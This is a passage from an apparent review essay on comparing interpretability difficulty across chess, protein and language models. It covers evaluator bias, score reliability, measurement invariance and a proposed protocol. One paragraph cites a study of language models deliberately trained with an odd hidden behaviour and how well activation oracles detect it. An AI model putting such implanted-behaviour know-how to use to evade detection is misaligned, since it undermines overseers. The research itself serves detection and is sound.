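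This blind spot also affects the null baseline. A judge that attends only to amino acids would reward Simon and Zou's shuffled protein model for its many single-amino-acid features and give the trained model little credit for its structural ones. This could hide most of the difference between the two models.

The researchers who studied BT4 report that language models also struggled to interpret chess features reliably, even when given the board, the squares where a feature was active and the squares its attention drew on. A low automated score for a chess feature may therefore reflect the judge's limitations more than how hard BT4 is to interpret.

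The instructions given to an explainer can cause its lack of knowledge to be recorded as a property of the feature. In *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026), a study of language models, the explainer states its confidence and may answer "Uninterpretable" if it finds no consistent pattern. This is better than forcing it to guess. But if the same explainer gave that answer for a protein feature, the feature would be recorded as uninterpretable even though the explainer may only have lacked the relevant biology. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, used GPT-5's complete set of labels for ESMC. Different instructions could yield a full set of labels or a long list of uninterpretable features for the same network.

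Adding a second judge may not make up for what the first doesn't know. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) had two language models rate text features without knowing which SAE each feature came from, and their rankings correlated at 0.74. Two judges that know little about proteins could agree just as closely and be wrong about the same features.

Changing the explainer while keeping the features fixed gives a more direct measure of its influence. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, did this with Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini, on about 250 features from each of two language models, and kept Gemini Flash as the scorer throughout. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation,

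ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within),

where σ²_between is the variance between features and σ²_within is the variance in the same feature's score when something else changes. An ICC of 1 means that the change makes no difference, and a value near 0 means that the scores hardly distinguish one feature from another. They count anything below 0.5 as poor. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for Pythia-160M and the second for Apertus-8B.

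| Score | Different explainer | Different sample of active examples | Reworded explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.57, 0.44 | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.86, 0.93 |
| Detection | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.82, 0.93 |
| Fuzzing | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.35, 0.16 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Detection scores are fairly robust to a change of explainer, unlike fuzzing scores. For simulation and detection, the choice of examples matters much more than the choice of explainer, so a knowledgeable evaluator helps little if a different set of passages would have changed the score. Average scores were stable under most of these changes, so the problem is worst for people who want to know which particular features are interpretable.

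Both explainers are general-purpose models, and the experiments used only text and code, so the study doesn't show how far a score falls when the judge doesn't know the subject. Measuring that would require scoring the same protein or chess features with judges that differ only in their knowledge of biology or chess. The Leela panel came close to doing this with people, but without separate scores for each player, it doesn't show the effect either.

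### Difficult for whom?

People disagree about whether an evaluator's knowledge is an error to remove or part of what "difficult" means. The definition D(M; B, α, T, A) follows the second view by including the analyst A. On this view, a Finnish text is hard for someone who reads only English, but it has no difficulty independent of a reader. Even measuring description length requires choosing a language, which amounts to choosing a reader.

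The opposing view is that a measurement of a model shouldn't depend on what the analyst knows. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* objects that the usual procedure mixes up a language model's skill at writing explanations with the feature's "intrinsic interpretability". Before using a language model, its method ranks features by stability, meaning how reliably they reappear when the SAE is retrained from a different random start. Haklay and colleagues similarly scored groups of heads by whether the heads are interchangeable.

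These measures don't depend on a judge's education, but they also don't test whether anyone understands what was measured. A feature can reappear in every training run and still mean nothing to anyone. Good results are evidence that the model has a stable structure to explain, which is only one condition for it to be easy to interpret.

An invented example shows how much is at stake in a comparison. A chess player needs 10 hours to explain a behaviour of a chess network and 60 for one of a protein model. A biologist needs 50 and 15. Each is right about which model is harder for them, and averaging their hours would only reflect how many players and biologists happened to take part. But if both needed 100 hours for some third model, it would be harder than the other two for either of them. This suggests a compromise, in which one model counts as harder than another for a group of evaluators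 G if

D(M₁; B₁, α, T, A) > D(M₂; B₂, α, T, A) for every A in G.

This rule will leave many pairs of models unranked, including the chess network and the protein model. Any ranking it does give is the same whichever member of the group did the work, but it still depends on who is in the group, so it isn't a property of the models alone.

Whether to remove the effect of the evaluator's knowledge from the score depends on the score's purpose. A hospital deciding whether its own staff can check a diagnostic model needs to know how hard the model is for those staff to interpret, given the gaps in their knowledge. A score that removed the effect of their knowledge would not describe the staff it employs. The unadjusted score also helps the hospital decide whether to hire a specialist or train its current staff.

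A developer who wants to know whether a new architecture has made models more readable needs a measure that excludes the evaluators' familiarity with the design as far as possible. Otherwise, the score may rise because the evaluators have become used to the design, and the developer may wrongly attribute the increase to the architecture. Someone who claims that chess networks have simpler mechanisms than language models needs the same kind of measure, since the claim is about the networks.

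The evaluator's knowledge can affect comparisons across scale even when the same person evaluates a small and a large language model on the same subject. The larger model may represent concepts that the evaluator has never learned, just as AlphaZero apparently represented chess concepts that the grandmasters studying it hadn't learned. Scores would then fall as models grew, even if the mechanisms were no more complex. Teaching the evaluator those concepts before scoring again, as Schut and colleagues did, would show how much of the fall comes from the concepts being new to the evaluator.

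## How should a comparison across models be designed?

Psychologists face a similar problem when they give one test to people with different backgrounds. *Child development with the D-score* gives the example of climbing stairs. Two children may be equally advanced, but the one who grew up around stairs has had more practice and is more likely to pass. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when people of equal ability from different groups have different chances of passing it. A total score that includes the stair-climbing item partly measures access to stairs.

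In interpretability, the groups are kinds of models, and the items are the features or behaviours that analysts try to explain. Features that respond to a single word are easy to explain even in a random network, so they raise a language model's score for a reason unrelated to what it has learned.

### What the score should measure

A test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, applies this idea to benchmarks for abilities such as reasoning. He argues that researchers should first write down a nomological network, a description of how the ability should relate to other things, and then check the scores against it. For example, reasoning scores should rise with scores for working memory (convergent validity) and be unrelated to scores for emotional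 intelligence (discriminant validity). Two independent benchmarks for the same task should also agree, and a score that people use to choose a model for a job should predict how well the model does that job.

The argument also applies to interpretability. A measure of how much work a model takes to interpret should predict how long auditors later need for it, and it should be unrelated to the width of the SAE dictionary. Existing measures often disagree. Two tests that Simon and Zou used on protein features correlated at only 0.11. Freiesleben notes that such a mismatch can mean that the measure is bad or that the expectation was wrong, and for language models he would usually suspect the benchmark first. In interpretability, the expectation deserves as much suspicion, because "difficulty" has several meanings. The transformer that does modular addition has a short description but took a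 long time to understand, so a measure in bits should rate it as easier than a measure in hours does.

Measurement invariance is a further requirement for comparing groups. As a simple model, write the score of a model from group g as

score = a_g + b_g · e,

where e is how easy the model is to interpret, b_g is how strongly the score responds to e, and a_g is the score when e is zero. *Measurement invariance of the strengths and difficulties questionnaire across socioeconomic status*, a study of a mental health questionnaire for children, describes three levels of invariance. Configural invariance means that the items group together in the same pattern in each group. Metric invariance also requires b_g to be the same, and scalar invariance requires a_g to be the same too. Only with scalar invariance does a difference in average scores reflect a difference in the construct.

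The high scores of random transformers suggest that a_g varies between models. Rescaling with a baseline and a ceiling, as was done for the chess and Othello networks, corrects for differences in a_g and b_g only if the baseline and the ceiling each correspond to the same ease of interpretation in every group. This is plausible for a baseline from untrained networks but less plausible for a ceiling from linear probes.

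### A protocol

1. Say which meaning of difficulty the claim concerns: complexity, reach or work.
2. Choose behaviours by one rule for all models. Analysts could draw inputs at random and explain the output on each, such as the move in a chess position, the next token on a web page or a hidden amino acid in a protein.
3. Fix the required accuracy, and the inputs that will test it, before anyone starts.
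4. Match the models on capability, or report difficulty over the whole range of capability.
5. Measure a null baseline for each model separately.
6. Have every analyst work on every type of model.
7. Publish several measures side by side.

Choosing items at random guards against reporting carefully selected examples and leaving out failures, a practice that Barez and colleagues criticise. Researchers must also decide how many items to draw. In a pilot with 80 neurons from the vision model DINOv2, Colin and colleagues found that covering more neurons was a better use of a fixed budget than measuring each one more carefully. The average score for a sample of 60 neurons was typically within 0.006 of the average for all 80, but each sample included three quarters of those 80 neurons. In a model with thousands of neurons and the same variation between them, an average over 60 would have a standard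 error of about 0.013.

The choice of test inputs matters as much as the pass mark. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model with a neuron that makes it choose the masculine form in Spanish. If the men and the doctors in its training data are the same people, the explanations "doctor" and "male" fit the neuron equally well. Only unusual inputs can show which is right. If one model's test includes such inputs and another's doesn't, the second model will look easier to explain.

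Researchers can easily match two language models on capability by choosing models with the same average error on the same text, but a chess network and a protein model share no error measure. Researchers can instead collect several models of each type and plot difficulty of interpretation against capability, as Gao and colleagues did for sparse language models. Within a field, one design is easier to interpret than another if its curve is lower at every level of capability that both reach. Across fields, the curves at least show whether the result depends on which models the researchers chose.

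Random networks and random circuits are the obvious null baselines. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) adds a baseline for the test itself, namely the best score that a rule can get without reading the explanation. Such rules exploit the way researchers put the test passages together. They beat the language-model scorers on every stored set of fuzzing data that the study measured. For human analysts, Barez and colleagues propose a similar subtraction:

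utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it).

If people can already predict 80% of a chess network's moves from knowing chess, an explanation that raises this to 85% has a utility of only 0.05.

Having each analyst study every model lets researchers separate differences between analysts from differences between models. With three analysts and three models, the first analyst could study the chess model, then the protein model, then the text model. The second could go in the order protein, text, chess, and the third in the order text, chess, protein. Each model then comes first, second and third once, which balances the effect of practice across models. One group of three is too small to separate practice from an analyst's aptitude for a particular subject, so researchers would need several groups, with analysts from each field.

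Barez and colleagues suggest reporting five things together: whether importance scores match the effects of interventions, how much of the behaviour the explanation covers, how stable the findings are, whether the parts are necessary and sufficient, and whether people can use the result. They concede that this takes a lot of resources and that any thresholds may be arbitrary. Van der Ben and colleagues treat reliability as a precondition for validity, which suggests checking stability first.

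### Separating breadth, capability and size

A chess network covers a narrower domain than a chatbot, is usually much smaller and is better at chess. Any of these differences could make it easier to interpret. Researchers could isolate the effect of the domain by training models of the same architecture and size separately on chess games, protein sequences and text. They could isolate the effect of breadth by narrowing a text corpus in stages, for example from the whole web to science to biology to papers on enzymes, while keeping the number of parameters and training tokens fixed. Analysts would then explain each model's behaviour on the same enzyme papers.

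The narrowest model would probably predict those papers best, because it can devote all its capacity to them. Researchers could match capability by comparing copies saved when each model reached the same error. But a copy saved early has had less training, and Gao and colleagues found that longer training generally made circuits larger in their sparse models. No design can vary breadth, size, capability and length of training independently, so researchers would have to report the comparison with equal training and again with equal capability. Repeating the comparison at several model sizes would show whether breadth matters more in small models, which have less room for many subjects.

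No published study appears to have fully carried out either design with interpretability as the outcome. Karvonen and colleagues compared chess and Othello transformers that share an architecture, but these cover only two board games. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) comes close to a matched design. It studies language models deliberately trained to have an odd behaviour, and it varies the training method and data while keeping the behaviour equally strong. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, scored 41.1% on models that had learned the behaviour directly and 16.3% on models that had learned it by distillation, which means imitating another model's outputs. So two models with the same architecture and equally strong behaviour can differ greatly in how easy that behaviour is to find.

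*The Model Organism Lottery* also mixed unrelated data into the training set to imitate the breadth of ordinary training. This didn't always make the behaviour harder to find, which is evidence against a simple rule that broader training makes models less interpretable. However, adding data while teaching one behaviour is a much smaller change than training on a broader corpus from the start.

*Pando* (2026) instead varies the complexity of the task and keeps model size constant. It fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, each to make yes-or-no decisions according to a known decision tree with a depth of one to four, and kept only models with an accuracy above 95%. Accuracy can still differ between the remaining models, since one with a shallow tree might reach 99.9% and one with a deep tree 95.5%. A model can also give the tree's answers without following its steps, so tree depth is a more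 certain measure of the task's complexity than of the mechanism's.

A fixed test is just as important when models differ in the breadth of their training. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) trained models on between 60 and 193 families of puzzles and tested all of them on the same 50 families. It measured accuracy, but the same design could be used to measure interpretability. Because each family had 50 training examples, the broader models also trained on more data, up to 9,650 examples compared with 3,000 for the narrowest. A study of breadth alone would keep the total constant by giving the broader models fewer examples per family.

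### Three models and four measures

In an invented example, analysts compare models A, B and C, which come from different fields. They find these averages:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit faithfulness | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Explanation score | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Description length (bits) | 340 | 500 | 630 |
| Hours per explanation | 11 | 24 | 26 |

Model A looks easiest to interpret and model C hardest on every measure, but 80% of the behaviours analysts studied in A were easy, compared with 50% in B and 20% in C. A behaviour counts as easy if a small reference network can learn to imitate it, which analysts can check without explaining the behaviour. The next table gives results for easy and hard behaviours separately, along with the null baselines.

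| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, easy and hard | 0.90, 0.70 | 0.88, 0.72 | 0.92, 0.72 |
| Faithfulness of random circuits | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Explanation score, easy and hard | 0.92, 0.82 | 0.88, 0.80 | 0.90, 0.78 |
| Explanation score of a random network | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Bits, easy and hard | 200, 900 | 180, 820 | 150, 750 |
| Hours, easy and hard | 5, 35 | 8, 40 | 4, 32 |

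The analysts match difficulty by giving easy and hard behaviours equal weight. A's average faithfulness becomes (0.90 + 0.70)/2 = 0.80, and rescaling against the baseline of 0.60 gives (0.80 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60) = 0.50. They leave bits and hours unscaled because the bit count already includes the bits needed to correct an explanation's mistakes, and the hours here come from a test that nobody could pass without an explanation.

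| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit faithfulness, rescaled | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Explanation score, rescaled | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Description length (bits) | 550 | 500 | 450 |
| Hours per explanation | 20 | 24 | 18 |

The first three measures now give the opposite ranking, with C easiest and A hardest. C also moves from hardest to easiest when measured by hours. The equal weighting doesn't cause this, because C does better than A and B on both easy and hard behaviours after rescaling.

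B has better circuits, explanation scores and description lengths than A, but A takes less time to interpret. Averaging the ranks would put B ahead and hide A's advantage in time, which matters most to an auditor with a deadline. Adding a second explanation score would shift the average further towards B, although it would hardly be new evidence. The rule for evaluators who disagree avoids this problem when applied to measures. Under that rule, one model counts as easier than another only if it is easier by every measure. This gives a partial order, in which some pairs, such as A and B, stay unranked.

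The analysts would report that C is easier than both A and B, leave A and B unranked, and explain the disagreement. But if each average number of hours has a standard error of 3, the 2-hour difference between C and A could be due to chance. Reducing the standard error of that difference to 1 hour would take about 18 times as many attempts. Until then, careful analysts would report that C is easier than A on three measures and that the difference in hours is inconclusive.

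### Do two models share an explanation?

A comparison of difficulty is easier to interpret if one knows whether the models work in the same way. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test for this that doesn't require anyone to state the explanation. For each model, they create variants by changing parts outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm intact. They then measure how well a linear transformation can turn one network's activations into another's. If two models share an algorithm, each should be about as similar to the other model as to its own variants. Their score, congruity, amounts to

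1 − |2p − 1|,

where p is the share of comparisons in which a model is closer to its own variant. It is 1 if p is 0.5 and 0 if the model is always closer to its own variant.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on a task with known answers, deciding whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms and generated 100 transformers for each. Congruity was high between transformers with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the four algorithms that sort the numbers, and averaged 0.01 between those four and the two that count. On IOI, earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 models share one circuit and Pythia models another. Congruity averaged 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

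Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B came out as equivalent on this task, so an analyst could study the smaller model and apply the explanation to the larger one. But Sun and Toneva cite a finding by Tigges and colleagues that circuits in larger models need more components even when the interpretation is the same. Comparing the models by circuit size would therefore make the larger one seem harder to interpret, even though its algorithmic explanation is no more complex.

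The method has limits as a tool for comparing models. It requires a circuit for each model, because the analyst has to know which parts can change. Sun and Toneva also found unexpectedly high congruity between two pairs of models from different families, which they can't fully explain. The test compares activations on paired inputs, so someone comparing a chess network with a language model would need to decide which positions correspond to which sentences, even though Sun and Toneva write that their framework doesn't depend on modality.

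### Stating the assumptions

Another proposal is that researchers should write down their identification assumptions, which is what economists call the conditions under which data support a causal claim. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that a good score doesn't by itself establish a causal claim about a mechanism. If changing a part's activation changes the output, the effect may have travelled through a parallel route that is normally inactive. To claim that this part normally causes the behaviour, researchers must also assume that no such route was involved.

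Lin and Liu want papers to say in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and to name the strategy that supports it. The main text should list the assumptions, give a test for each or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumption failed. For the original IOI paper, the list would include the assumptions that the circuit contains every route for the task, that patching does not activate a parallel circuit, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour.

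Lin and Liu audited ten papers of their choosing and found no section dedicated to such assumptions. They report the same for a larger set of 30, but the coders of that set read only titles, abstracts and similar details, so they couldn't tell what the main text contained. The two coders also often disagreed about how much a paper had disclosed. The case for disclosure doesn't depend on these counts. Lin and Liu acknowledge that the new sections could become boilerplate, and they want reviewers to look for real tests.

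Researchers who compare models need to disclose more than those who study one model, because an assumption can hold in one model and fail in another. If ablation activates a backup route in the language model but not in the chess network, the language model's circuit will seem less necessary even if the two circuits matter equally. Researchers should say which assumption, if false, would reverse their ranking. In the example with A, B and C, it could be that an easy behaviour in A is as easy as an easy behaviour in C.

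### Is there a common scale?

Even if the rest of the protocol is accepted, chess, proteins and text may have no common scale of difficulty. Psychologists detect a biased test item by comparing people of equal ability. Doing the same here would require a chess network and a language model already known to be equally easy to interpret, which is what the comparison was supposed to establish. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) addresses a similar problem with benchmarks translated into several languages. Language itself affects how well models perform, so there is no clear way to match the groups on ability. The study therefore checks whether the test items keep the same order in every language.

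Interpretability researchers could similarly check whether copying is easier to explain than counting, and counting easier than planning, in each type of model. Finding the same order in each would suggest that the measure responds to the same thing in all of them. It wouldn't show that a score of 0.7 means the same in each type, because adding a constant to every score from a chess model would leave the order unchanged.

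A comparison can be useful without putting all models on a common scale. Suppose analysts draw 20 outputs at random from a chess network and 20 from a language model, then spend up to 20 hours trying to explain each one, with a pass mark fixed in advance. They explain 14 of the chess network's outputs and 5 of the language model's. If there were no real difference between the models, a gap at least this large would arise in about one in a hundred such comparisons. The result is a testable claim about those two models, those analysts and that way of drawing outputs. Other researchers can repeat the comparison with a different pass mark or different analysts.

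Such claims can't always be chained. Analysts might match a chess network with a protein model by pairing moves with amino acids, and match the protein model with a language model by pairing whole proteins with paragraphs. If the chess network is easier to interpret in the first comparison and the protein model is easier in the second, it doesn't follow that the chess network is easier than the language model, because the two comparisons used different tasks for the protein model.
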